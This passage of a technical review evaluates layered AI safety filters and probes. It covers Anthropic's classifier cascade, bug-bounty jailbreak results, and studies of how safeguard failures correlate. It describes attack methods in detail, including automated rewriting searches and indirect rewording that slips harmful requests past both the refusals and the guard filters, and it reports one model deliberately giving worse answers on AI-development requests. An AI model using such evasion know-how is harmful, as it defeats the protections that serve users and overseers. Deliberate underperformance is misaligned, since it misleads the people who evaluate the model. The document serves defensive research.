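Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks were not used in training. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a separate filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, but it flagged more harmless science requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone, and better than combining two separate filters, because the two tended to make different mistakes. This fits the finding from open models that the activations often still contain a harm signal when the model goes on to answer. Anthropic tuned the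 mixture on the same exchanges it used for the test, which inflates the result a little, though an equal mixture did nearly as well.

In the final design the probe reads every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to the separate filter, and the two scores then count together:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × separate filter's score

Starting in December 2025, Anthropic ran this system for a month in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic, scoring conversations without affecting them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. In the units used above, that is 55 per 1,000 exchanges instead of 433, a further eightfold reduction, which matches the factor Anthropic reports.

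| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 test queries | Compute (input and output filters = 100) | Production refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter and output filter | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe with separate filter | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

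The clearest improvement is in the compute column. The final design would add less than 1% to the compute needed to run a model, assuming the old pair of filters still added about 24%. The models differ, and the estimate is rough.

The vulnerability rates are less precise than they look because they rest on few cases. At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer designs combined had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which supports the general approach better than it supports the ranking of those three. Anthropic also changed the test conditions partway through the series by replacing half of the questions and raising the rewards, and the filters guarded different Claude models. No participant found an attack on the final design that worked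 on all eight questions. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks against the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Most of the apparent sevenfold drop in Anthropic's refusal rate, from 0.38% in its first paper to 0.05% in the final design, comes from changes other than the new architecture, since a rebuilt version of the first design refused only 0.073% and the simpler cascade refused less than the final design. A production refusal rate is also not the same as a false positive rate, because some of the blocked requests really are harmful.

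### Which subjects the filters cover

All of these results concern weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists blocking filters for harmful chemistry and biology as standard on the company's recent frontier models. For Fable 5, Anthropic added filters on cybersecurity, a wider range of biology and chemistry, attempts to train a rival model from Claude's answers, and work that would speed up the development of frontier AI.

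OpenAI also reserves its most compute-intensive checks for a narrow range of subjects. According to Anthropic, which cites the system cards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to check whether a conversation concerns biology. A second classifier, which takes more compute, examines only the conversations that do. Topics are easier to recognise than attacks, but the first stage passes on harmless biology questions as well as dangerous ones. Anthropic's probe is designed to detect attacks from the start.

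Like OpenAI, Anthropic acts against users as well as individual answers. CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* that in 2026 the company blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

For most other harms, Anthropic relies on lighter checks. It describes a set of Claude models, some fine-tuned and some only given instructions, that watch conversations for particular violations of its usage policy. The company can respond by changing how the chatbot interprets a request instead of cutting off the answer. To detect images of child sexual abuse, it compares uploads with databases of known material.

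The results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how much depends on the model's own behaviour when no strong output filter covers a subject. Anthropic found that the new model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that it needed improvement in some areas of child safety. The company largely corrected both problems by rewriting the system prompt of its own chat app, and it plans to address them in training for later models. If a strong output filter had covered these subjects, Anthropic could have made the fix there. The system prompt change also does not help businesses that run the same model under their own instructions.

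Since June 2026 Anthropic has added a check that covers more kinds of harm but does not block anything. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Claude writes a short assessment of each conversation, hidden from the user, straight after its reply. The assessment can record the type of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused. On Fable 5, this method found 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both missed. If an attacker misleads Claude about a request, Claude may also assess the conversation wrongly. Anthropic acknowledges that deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards can escape the check.

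Filters also protect only the traffic that passes through them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an 11-month gap in which Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Testing a filter's recall would not reveal such a gap.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 with the same weights. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant filters lifted, and put Fable 5 on general release with the filters on. Trained refusal is stored in the weights, so the two versions share it, and any difference between them comes from the layers outside the model. For this reason, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for deception and cooperation with misuse and expected Fable 5 to behave similarly.

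Mythos 5 and Fable 5 score about the same in most subjects. In cybersecurity, Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, while Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's filter flags. The filter limits how capable the answering model is, and whether the user gets something harmful depends on what Opus 4.8 is able to answer and what it refuses.

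According to *Behold Mythos!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 at first gave deliberately worse answers to requests about building advanced AI. Two days after the release, Anthropic revised the system card to describe a fallback to an Opus model for these requests as well. A fallback with a notice lets outside testers see that a filter acted, but they could easily mistake a degraded answer for the best the model can do.

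Another comparison comes from Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic ran through a benchmark of cyberattacks in several stages, with ten challenges and five attempts at each. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the filters had three settings:

| Filter setting | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
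| Verified defenders | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Verified teams that simulate attacks | 0 of 50 | 34 |

Without the blocks, the model completed 68% of the attempts, so its trained refusals did little to prevent these operations. This may be intended, because the teams at the third setting have permission to attack the systems they test. In this subject, safety with general users depends almost entirely on the filter. However, the benchmark measures skill at cyber operations and does not include attempts to get past the filter.

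To test Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic turned to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, along with a public bounty programme, its own staff and other outside testers. The company judged overall that breaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It also said that testing had found no universal jailbreaks, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. The UK institute had earlier tested versions of the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

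This protection came with a far higher rate of intervention. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's filters intervened in under 5% of sessions, while its weapons filter of a few months earlier intervened in 0.05% of traffic. The figures are not directly comparable, because one session can contain many messages and Fable 5's filters cover more subjects. But the gap is large enough for users to notice, and the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the safeguards overeager.

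Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives, but kept blocking work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. With the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic let any user search source code for vulnerabilities. Because the model was more capable at cyber tasks, the company chose a wider safety margin elsewhere and accepted that the filters would still block some harmless requests.

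In early testing of Fable 5.2, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic describes the safeguards as equally robust. Fewer blocks can't confirm that, because the count falls whether the filter raises fewer false alarms or misses more harmful requests. Telling the two apart requires attack success rates for both versions on the same attacks.

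### Results with and without safeguards

Such comparisons are possible only when a company publishes results for more than one configuration. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that every developer of frontier models should test its models with and without mitigations, which include both refusal training and filters, and report both sets of results.

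They argue that the two tests measure different things. A test without mitigations estimates how much harm the model could do if someone got past its safeguards. Someone could do that by attacking it successfully in the chat, by training it further through a service offered to customers, or by stealing the weights. A test with mitigations estimates what someone can get from the product as sold. It sets only a lower limit on the harm, because testers can't try every attack.

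Either result alone can mislead. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a test may look safe to release openly, yet become dangerous once someone removes its refusals. Answering every such request may pose little risk if the model can't provide dangerous information. Bowen and colleagues would still want that model's developer to strengthen its safeguards, because the next model may be able to provide more.

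One practical objection is that detailed results about dangerous abilities could help an attacker. Bowen and colleagues therefore propose sending the full results to approved government bodies and letting companies publish less, for instance only whether a model crossed a set threshold. Another objection is that a version without mitigations may not exist, since some developers teach helpfulness and refusal together. The company would then have to train one specially for the test, which costs money and creates a dangerous model that it must keep secure.

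When they surveyed company documents in early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that few developers reported both:

| Developer and model | Without mitigations | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes, with scores | Yes, with scores |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, as thresholds crossed or not | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, but no specific refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
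| Alibaba, Qwen2 | No | A brief test |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

Meta published only one sentence about its results on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and it did not specify which version of the model it had tested. In Meta's cybersecurity tests, models that it described as running without guardrails still refused some requests. Anthropic called its test version "low-refusal" but did not report how often it refused. If a model said to have no guardrails still refuses part of a test, the result understates what the model can do.

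Outside testers mostly evaluated models with their safeguards in place. The UK institute did so in its 2024 assessment of four leading models, as did METR, an independent research organisation, in its tests of several OpenAI and Anthropic models. Bowen and colleagues suggest this may be because testers had limited access to versions without safeguards. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers would have required companies to compare a model's risk with and without mitigations.

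Reporting has changed since that survey, but unevenly. For each test in its document on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic chose whether to run the model with or without the added safeguards and labelled the choice. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests for GPT-5.6 without the full set of production safeguards.

Even when a developer reports results both with no mitigations and with all of them, readers can't separate the effect of refusal training from that of the filters. On the prompts from Anthropic's bounty programme, those two results would be 16% and 0.5%. A reader could see that the safeguards worked, but not that refusal training removed only two percentage points and the filters nearly all the rest. Calculating *r* also requires the 14% result for the model with refusal training on and filters off.

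## How the error rates of stacked layers combine

Developers seldom publish results for each combination of layers, so anyone who wants to know how much a set of safeguards achieves often has only a separate error rate for each one. The usual next step is to multiply those rates. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, work through a typical case. A model refuses 60% of a certain kind of attack, an input filter stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%. Their miss rates are therefore 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, and the share of attacks that gets past all three is

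0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06

By this calculation, only 6% of attacks succeed, even though the best single layer misses 30%. Darapaneni and colleagues chose the rates for illustration and did not measure them.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. An input filter that stops 70% of all attacks must also stop 70% of the attacks that the model would answer. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that the same input can get past two layers built from the same family of models, and that a request in Telugu written in Latin script will get past two filters that can't process it. A layer also adds little if the attack doesn't pass through it. In their example, an input filter reduces the success rate of instructions hidden in a retrieved document only from 80% to 76%, because the filter doesn't check retrieved documents.

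### The exact formula for two layers

For two layers, an exact formula takes the place of the independence assumption:

residual rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ is the share of harmful requests that the first layer misses. If that layer is the model's trained refusal, *p*₁ is the share that the model answers harmfully. The second layer's miss rate is *p*₂, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is zero if a miss by one layer doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, positive if the misses tend to fall on the same requests, and negative if they tend to fall on different ones. The square root converts the correlation into a share of requests.

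Suppose the model answers 20% of harmful requests and the filter misses 10%. With *ρ* = 0, the residual rate is the product of the two, 2%. The square root of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 is 0.12, so with *ρ* = 0.5 the residual rate is 2% + 0.5 × 12% = 8%, four times as high. The filter's overall recall is 90% in both cases, but its recall on the requests that the model answers, *r* in the earlier formula, falls from 90% to 60%.

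The correlation cannot reach 1 in this example, because the layers miss different numbers of requests. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the highest possible value, which with *p*₂ as the smaller miss rate is

highest *ρ* = √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₁) / (*p*₁(1 − *p*₂)))

If the model misses 20% of harmful requests and the filter misses 10%, the correlation between their misses can be at most 0.67. At that maximum, the model answers every harmful request that the filter misses, so 10% get past both.

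Small correlations between the layers' errors matter more as the layers get better. If two layers each miss 1% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, both will miss 0.01% of them. A correlation of 0.1 raises that to about 0.11%, or eleven times the rate for independent errors.

The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of a correlation, so it can't predict a residual rate from separate miss rates. Finding *ρ* requires running both layers on the same requests, and anyone who has done that can count the requests both missed. With three or more layers, even the correlations between all the pairs don't determine the residual rate.

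Yang's own measurements show how much *ρ* can vary. Yang tested safeguards that check each action an AI agent tries to take through software tools before the agent carries it out. On 560 actions that should have been blocked, two recent commercial models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. Together they missed 5.2%, whereas independent errors would give 1.1%, so *ρ* was about 0.43. A set of fixed text-matching rules combined with one judge missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. But that 1.3% is only seven actions, too few to prove independence, and nobody was adapting the actions to get past the safeguards.

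### Seven safeguards under automated attack

Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, studied chat models under an attack that does adapt. They worked with two open models from 2023: Vicuna-7B, which has weak refusal training, and Meta's Llama 2 7B, which refuses far more readily. Around each model they put seven safeguards:

- a guard model with 8 billion parameters
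- two activation probes, one on an early layer of the network and one on a middle layer
- two filters that look for unusual text, one using how likely a language model finds the wording and the other using a statistic about its tokens
- a prompt that primes the model to refuse
- a program that alters several copies of the request, gets a reply to each and returns one from the majority, whether that is to refuse or to answer

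The attack was a program that automatically rewrote 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. It worked on each safeguard separately, in three runs with different random starting points. Alotaibi and colleagues also used a second rewriting program that made far fewer attempts, a median of 24 per request instead of 720. The results for Vicuna with the long and the short search were as follows:

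| Safeguard | Attack success, long search | Attack success, short search | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Altered copies | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Token statistic | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |

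Five of the seven safeguards made no measurable difference against the long search. Each run against a safeguard started from the rewritten requests produced by the run without one, so it had more attempts in total. The two values of 75% therefore don't mean that a safeguard helped the attacker.

The guard model looks excellent against the long search and poor against the short one, even though the short search made a thirtieth as many attempts. Alotaibi and colleagues found that the guard model more often classified the short search's rewritten requests as harmless. The refusal prompt had the worst result against the long search and the best against the short one. A miss rate therefore depends on both the safeguard and the attack, and multiplying rates from tests that used different attacks can greatly misstate the combined miss rate.

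### A control with no safeguards

Before examining whether two safeguards share a weakness, Alotaibi and colleagues measured how similar two runs of the same attack are with no safeguard. They compared which requests succeeded in each of the three long searches against plain Vicuna. The correlations between runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620.

That agreement arises because some requests are easier to get answered than others, and the attack tends to succeed on the easy ones each time. No safeguard could have caused it. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore show a correlation of about 0.62 between their failures, and only a clearly higher value would be evidence that two safeguards share a weakness of their own.

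### Three meanings of failing together

Two safeguards can fail together in three senses, and Alotaibi and colleagues measured each one.

In the loosest sense of a shared weakness, an attacker can get the same harmful content past either safeguard, using whatever wording works against each. Among the fifteen pairs that did not include the guard model, the correlations ran from 0.488 to 0.646. The experiment did not show that any of these pairs was more correlated than two runs against the undefended model, which served as the control. Only five pairs exceeded the control's figure of 0.620, the highest by 0.026, while the control's own three values differed by 0.094. Without the control, the correlations would have looked like strong evidence of shared weaknesses. When Alotaibi and colleagues adjusted for how easily the undefended model complied with each request, the average correlation fell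 from 0.585 to 0.171.

The safeguards are still not independent. The residual rate depends on the size of *ρ*, not its cause, so failures that coincide because some requests are easy raise the rate as much as failures that coincide because two filters work alike.

A stricter sense is that both safeguards miss the same input. This is closer to how a chatbot works, since every layer receives the same wording of the request. Alotaibi and colleagues collected 800 rewritten requests from the searches and tested every safeguard on all of them. On Vicuna, the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of the 800, so both returned the model's own answers and their correlation was 1. Each also had a correlation of 1 with using no safeguard. The high correlation between the two filters is therefore no evidence of how they work, because neither blocked a request.

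The same test on Llama 2 shows why a count of blocked requests can mislead. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 requests (64% recall), but nearly all of those would have failed to get a harmful answer anyway. The token statistic blocked only 295 (37% recall), but many of those would have succeeded, so it gave more protection than the probe on these inputs.

The last sense concerns the whole pipeline, with the attacker working against every layer at once. The predictions in this table are the share of requests on which the long search had beaten every safeguard in separate runs:

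| Pipeline | Predicted success | Measured success | Best safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Vicuna, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Llama 2, all seven | 0.3% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Llama 2, without the guard model | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

With the guard model in place, attacks succeeded too rarely for the comparison to be very informative. Without it, the six remaining safeguards together did worse than predicted on both models. On Vicuna they still did somewhat better than the best of the six alone, but on Llama 2 they did not.

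Answering the question in one sense does not answer it in the others. Two safeguards may let through the same harmful content but never the same wording of it, which makes the pipeline safer than attacks on each one separately suggest. But an attacker who works against the whole pipeline may find wordings that no search against a single safeguard produced. Some safeguards also change what later ones receive, and testing one safeguard at a time can't detect that.

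Multiplying two filters' separate success rates can underestimate how often an attack gets past both. On Vicuna, attacks succeeded on 72% of requests against the likelihood filter and 74% against the token statistic. Multiplying these rates gives 53%. With their measured correlation of 0.604, the exact formula gives 65%, which is also the share of requests on which both separate attacks succeeded. When the attack faced the two filters together, it succeeded on 72%, no less often than against the likelihood filter alone. Multiplication is especially misleading here because each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so the product counts them twice.

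Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the gap between predicted and measured success to interactions between safeguards. For pairs of filters that block almost nothing, randomness in the attack is a simpler explanation. The prediction requires two separate runs to succeed on the same request, while an attack on the pipeline has to succeed only once. Two runs against plain Vicuna that each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62 between them, would both succeed on about 67%. That is 7 points below the rate for one run, with no safeguards involved, and the measured gaps for the four pairs they tested were 7 to 9 points. The prediction still underestimates the attack's success, but the gap is weak evidence that the safeguards interfere with one another.

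An earlier version of the paper had quite different results. It reported correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 for fifteen pairs, the figures Yang cites, but had no repeated runs to compare them with. It also found that an attack on six safeguards together never succeeded, although results from separate attacks had implied a 19% success rate. For the current version, Alotaibi and colleagues gave each run its own random starting point, because two searches with the same starting point could follow the same steps. They also set the filters' thresholds on text from outside the test. In the earlier version's checks, this change of thresholds alone had raised the success rate against the token statistic from 35% to 64%. The results change so much with the setup that there is reason for caution about any single correlation.

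### False refusals

Stacked safeguards also accumulate mistakes on harmless requests, because one block or refusal is enough to stop an answer. If the safeguards made these mistakes independently, the share of harmless requests that went unanswered would be

1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*₇)

where each *f* is the share that goes unanswered with one safeguard in place. Correlation has the opposite effect here from its effect on attacks. If several safeguards refuse the same harmless requests, fewer requests are affected in total.

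Alotaibi and colleagues tested this on 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones. They counted a false refusal whenever a filter blocked a request or Vicuna declined it. If the safeguards' mistakes were independent, together they would refuse 81% of the requests. But the mistakes overlapped, and only 60% of the requests were refused by at least one safeguard when each ran separately. A developer would therefore expect the complete pipeline to refuse 60%, but it refused 83%.

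No safeguard had refused any of the extra 23 requests by itself. The evidence that the safeguards interact is stronger here than it was for attacks, because the harmless requests were fixed and the result was the same in all three runs. Two of the safeguards change how the model produces its answer, which affects the activations that the probes read. The pipeline refused 398 of a separate set of 400 harmless requests.

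These requests resemble harmful ones, so the rates would be lower on ordinary traffic, but the pipelines can still be compared. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together refused 82% of the harmless requests and let 57% of the attacks succeed, while the guard model alone refused 26% and let 3% succeed. Adding the other six to the guard model greatly increased false refusals without measurably improving protection against the long search.

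### Graders that decline to grade

The grader in this study was a language model with its own safety training, and it refused to grade 240 of the 8,003 answers. Alotaibi and colleagues gave those answers to a model from another developer, which graded all 240 and judged 167 of them harmful. Many automated pipelines would record a missing grade as "not harmful" and so would have mislabeled most of these answers.

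Counting the missing grades as harmless would have lowered the long search's success rate by 7 to 9 points for most safeguards, and from 74% to 66% for the undefended model. The guard model's 3% would not have changed, because it had blocked nearly everything before it reached the grader. Counting grader refusals as harmless can therefore distort both overall success rates and comparisons between safeguards, because it makes weak safeguards look better than they are.

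One of the researchers also graded 618 answers without seeing the automatic grades. On most of them, the automatic grader had refused or had given inconsistent grades across five attempts. The researcher judged 494 harmful, compared with 402 for the automatic graders, so the automatic grades probably understate attack success on these difficult cases. Replacing them with the researcher's grades raised success rates by up to 6 points and lowered the control's average correlation from 0.620 to 0.594. Five of the fifteen pairs without the guard model had been slightly above the control on the automatic grades, but none was after the replacement.

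### From small open models to commercial systems

Vicuna and Llama 2 are both small and more than three years old, but the long search succeeded on 74% of requests against plain Vicuna and only about 15% against plain Llama 2. Llama 2 produced so few successes that the three correlations between its control runs (0.504, 0.237 and 0.171) were too unstable to use for comparison. Alotaibi and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best where safeguards are weak, and it would be harder still to apply to a strong commercial system. Anthropic's bounty programme found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries against its final design, which is too few failures to estimate a correlation.

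The safeguards differ from commercial ones too. The early-layer probe distinguished two collections of harmless text better than it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so it had largely learned to recognise topics. Its failure is weak evidence about the probe in Anthropic's cascade, which caught nearly all the attacks in the company's test. The experiments also covered only single messages, whereas real attackers can spread a request over a conversation. On a commercial service, though, an attacker who made hundreds of attempts per request would risk losing the account.

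The particular correlations and success rates therefore do not apply to the company results described earlier, but the distinction between attacking a complete pipeline and replaying old attacks does. The estimate of 96% for *r* comes from a fixed sample of prompts that Anthropic replayed, and new attacks on the finished system could give a lower figure. The bounty programmes tested the finished system directly, but their results don't separate the model's failures from the filters'.

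OpenAI trains refusals separately from its classifiers to lower *ρ*. This is reasonable to try, but Alotaibi and colleagues' results show that layers with quite different designs can still fail on the same requests because those requests are easy for the model to answer.

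## Do filters catch the requests the model would answer?

Measuring how often a filter and a model's trained refusals fail together requires testing both on the same requests. Karne did this with one chatbot model and seven filters, without any attack program. The tests varied only how openly each request stated its aim. With that change alone, the share of requests that one filter missed and the model answered rose from under 1% to about half.

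### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and prepared each at three levels of explicitness. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it with nothing softened. Each original request was kept as the version it matched, and a language model, usually Claude Opus 5, wrote the other two. Opus 5 and a second Claude model then scored the versions for explicitness from 1 to 10 and checked that each was still a request for the same thing. The average scores were 3.3 for the indirect versions, 6.2 for the direct and 9.1 for the blunt.

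Because Opus 5 was partly judging its own work, the human check carries more weight. Two people looked at 100 sets of three versions. They found the same intent in 97% and 100% of the sets, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they ranked all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33% of the sets, compared with 17% by guessing. These results support the contrast between indirect wording and the other two levels well, but support the contrast between direct and blunt wording much less.

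Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters, and counted a version as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. The model answered 340 of the 647 indirect versions (53%), 71 of the direct ones (11%) and 12 of the blunt ones (2%). The numbers would be lower with a single try, though a real user can also ask again.

For 344 requests, the model refused the blunt version every time but answered a softer one. To check whether the softer versions were simply milder requests that the model was right to answer, Karne had the answers graded against the original request. Two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344 requests (86%). Two people who read 200 of the answers rated nearly all of them harmful.

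### Recall on refused and answered requests

A filter lowers the residual rate only by catching requests that the model would answer, so the relevant recall is *r*, the share of those requests it catches. Totals for a complete system don't show *r*. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated a filter's refusals from those of the models behind it. When the filter read the same disguised requests as the models, it produced only 41% to 45% of the refusals. This split doesn't give *r* either, because the filter acts first and blocks some requests that the model would have refused.

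Karne ran the model on every request with no filter in front of it, and so could measure *r* directly. Four of the filters were guard models that read only the text of the request: Llama Guard 3 from Meta, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before classifying the request. The other three read Gemma's activations. Two were probes, one using a single token and the other weighing all the tokens in the request. The third, Latent Guard, compares the activations at the end of a request with the averages for known harmful and harmless requests.

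The table shows each filter's recall when it is set to flag 1% of ordinary chats. The last column counts leaks among the 344 requests whose outcome changed with wording.

| Filter | Indirect, refused | Indirect, answered | Direct, refused | Direct, answered | Leaks out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 83% | 35% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 91% | 69% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 89% | 73% | 177 |
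| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 78% | 39% | 153 |
| Single-token probe | 67% | 21% | 84% | 35% | 270 |
| All-token probe | 71% | 22% | 97% | 68% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 78% | 28% | 261 |

All seven filters caught a smaller share of the requests the model answered than of those it refused, on both direct and indirect wording. OpenAI's filter came closest to catching both equally on indirect wording, but on direct wording it caught answered requests at half the rate of refused ones. Its verdicts on 17% to 25% of requests changed from one run to the next, so Karne used the majority verdict of three runs.

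Llama Guard 3 shows how far such results can be from independence. On the direct versions, it missed 23% of all 647 requests. If its misses had nothing to do with which requests the model answers, it would also have missed 23% of the 71 answered ones, or about 16. It missed 65% of them, or 46. As shares of all the direct requests, that gives

leak rate under independence = 11% × 23% ≈ 2.5%

measured leak rate = 11% × 65% ≈ 7.1%

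The measured rate is 2.8 times the expected one, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between the two layers' misses.

On the indirect versions of the requests, the correlation between the filter's misses and the model's answers matters less because the filter misses most of them anyway. Llama Guard 3 missed 85% of the indirect requests overall and 96% of those the model answered. About 50% of the indirect requests got past both the filter and the model's refusals, compared with the 45% expected if the two failed independently.

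The filter tends to miss the requests that the model answers, and this is clearest when the three wordings are combined. Llama Guard 3 missed about 38% of all 1,941 versions but about 89% of the 423 that the model answered. Testing only with blunt requests would hide this pattern, because the filter flagged 94% of those and the model answered only 12 of them.

At the threshold Karne set, WildGuard missed more than half of the indirect harmful requests that the model answered. Another common measure also obscures these misses, because WildGuard scored a randomly chosen indirect harmful request higher than a randomly chosen ordinary chat 96% of the time.

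A looser threshold catches more requests but also flags more ordinary chats. When Karne let the guard models flag up to 10% of ordinary chats, far too many for a public service, WildGuard's leaks fell to 39, while Llama Guard 3 still had 272. At a limit of 0.1%, each of the four guard models leaked between 298 and all 344 requests. The number of leaks also depends on which ordinary chats are used to set the threshold. With a second public collection, WildGuard's leaks rose from 177 to 258 and Qwen3Guard's from 245 to 330.

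The refused and answered requests at any one level differ, so the filters might miss more of the answered ones because those are less serious. Karne checked this by sorting the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, recall across the four guard models together was higher on refused requests than on answered ones, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. Differences between categories therefore can't explain the whole gap, although severity may still vary within a category.

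A second open model, Qwen3-32B, gave similar results. It answered 482 indirect, 114 direct and 27 blunt versions, and the wording changed whether it answered for 470 requests. The best of the four guard models let through 195 of those requests, and the worst let through 422.

### Why blunt wording affects both layers

Karne attributes this to the model and the filters both treating explicit wording as evidence of harm. Softer wording weakens the harm signal inside Gemma, as described earlier, and has a similar effect inside the guard model Qwen3Guard. There, the harm signal for the 344 requests fell by 2.1 standard deviations between the blunt version and the version that Gemma answered. The same rewording therefore makes the model more likely to answer a request and the filter less likely to flag it.

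To test whether explicitness itself changes a filter's verdict, Karne manipulated Qwen3Guard's activations and left the text alone. The method resembles the one that researchers used to find a refusal direction:

explicitness direction = mean activation (blunt versions) − mean activation (indirect versions)

Karne computed this direction from half of the requests, then added it to the activations for the indirect requests in the other half that Gemma had answered. Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of these without the change, 57% with a fifth of the average difference between blunt and indirect requests added, 91% with half added, and 100% with all of it added. With random changes of the same size, it flagged 26% to 28%.

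This could still be an effect of harm, since blunt versions also produce a stronger harm signal. Karne therefore removed the part of the direction that overlaps with the harm direction. Adding half of the average difference then raised the flag rate to 57% instead of 91%, and adding all of it raised the rate to 85%. Karne also computed an explicitness direction from 450 harmless requests in three wordings. Adding half and all of that difference raised the rate to 70% and 96%, respectively. So a direction learned only from harmless requests could make the filter flag most of the answered requests. However, the test covers one guard model, and removing a single harm direction may leave other information about harm.

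*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reports that this explanation fits some activation probes and not others. Across 15 open models, the study compared probes that read the end of the request with probes that read the last marker before the reply. As Karne's account would predict, scores at the end of the request mostly reflected the wording and had little to do with whether that particular model would refuse. Scores at the last marker followed the model's decision. A probe there can miss a request because the model is already set to answer it, which makes the probe a poor independent check on the model.

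The probes at the last marker nevertheless seemed to outperform the model. The median model refused 32% of reworded harmful requests, while Latent Guard at that position caught 44% with the same number of false alarms. But the researchers identified refusals by stock phrases. When they audited 135 replies that lacked those phrases, all to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. Much of the probe's advantage therefore came from refusals and partial answers that the phrase list had missed. The same flaw weakens their finding that Llama Guard 3 caught refused requests 4.2 times as often as answered ones. Karne reached a similar finding using a language model to judge the replies, and its refusal labels matched those of two human annotators almost exactly.

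### Pairs of filters

A second filter helps only if it catches requests the first one misses without adding too many false alarms. Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven filters, counting a request as caught if either filter flagged it. With their thresholds unchanged, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard together missed 108 of the 344 requests and flagged 1.8% of ordinary chats. gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153, but only 116 when its threshold was loosened so that it also flagged 1.8% of ordinary chats. At the same false-alarm rate, then, adding WildGuard caught only eight more requests.

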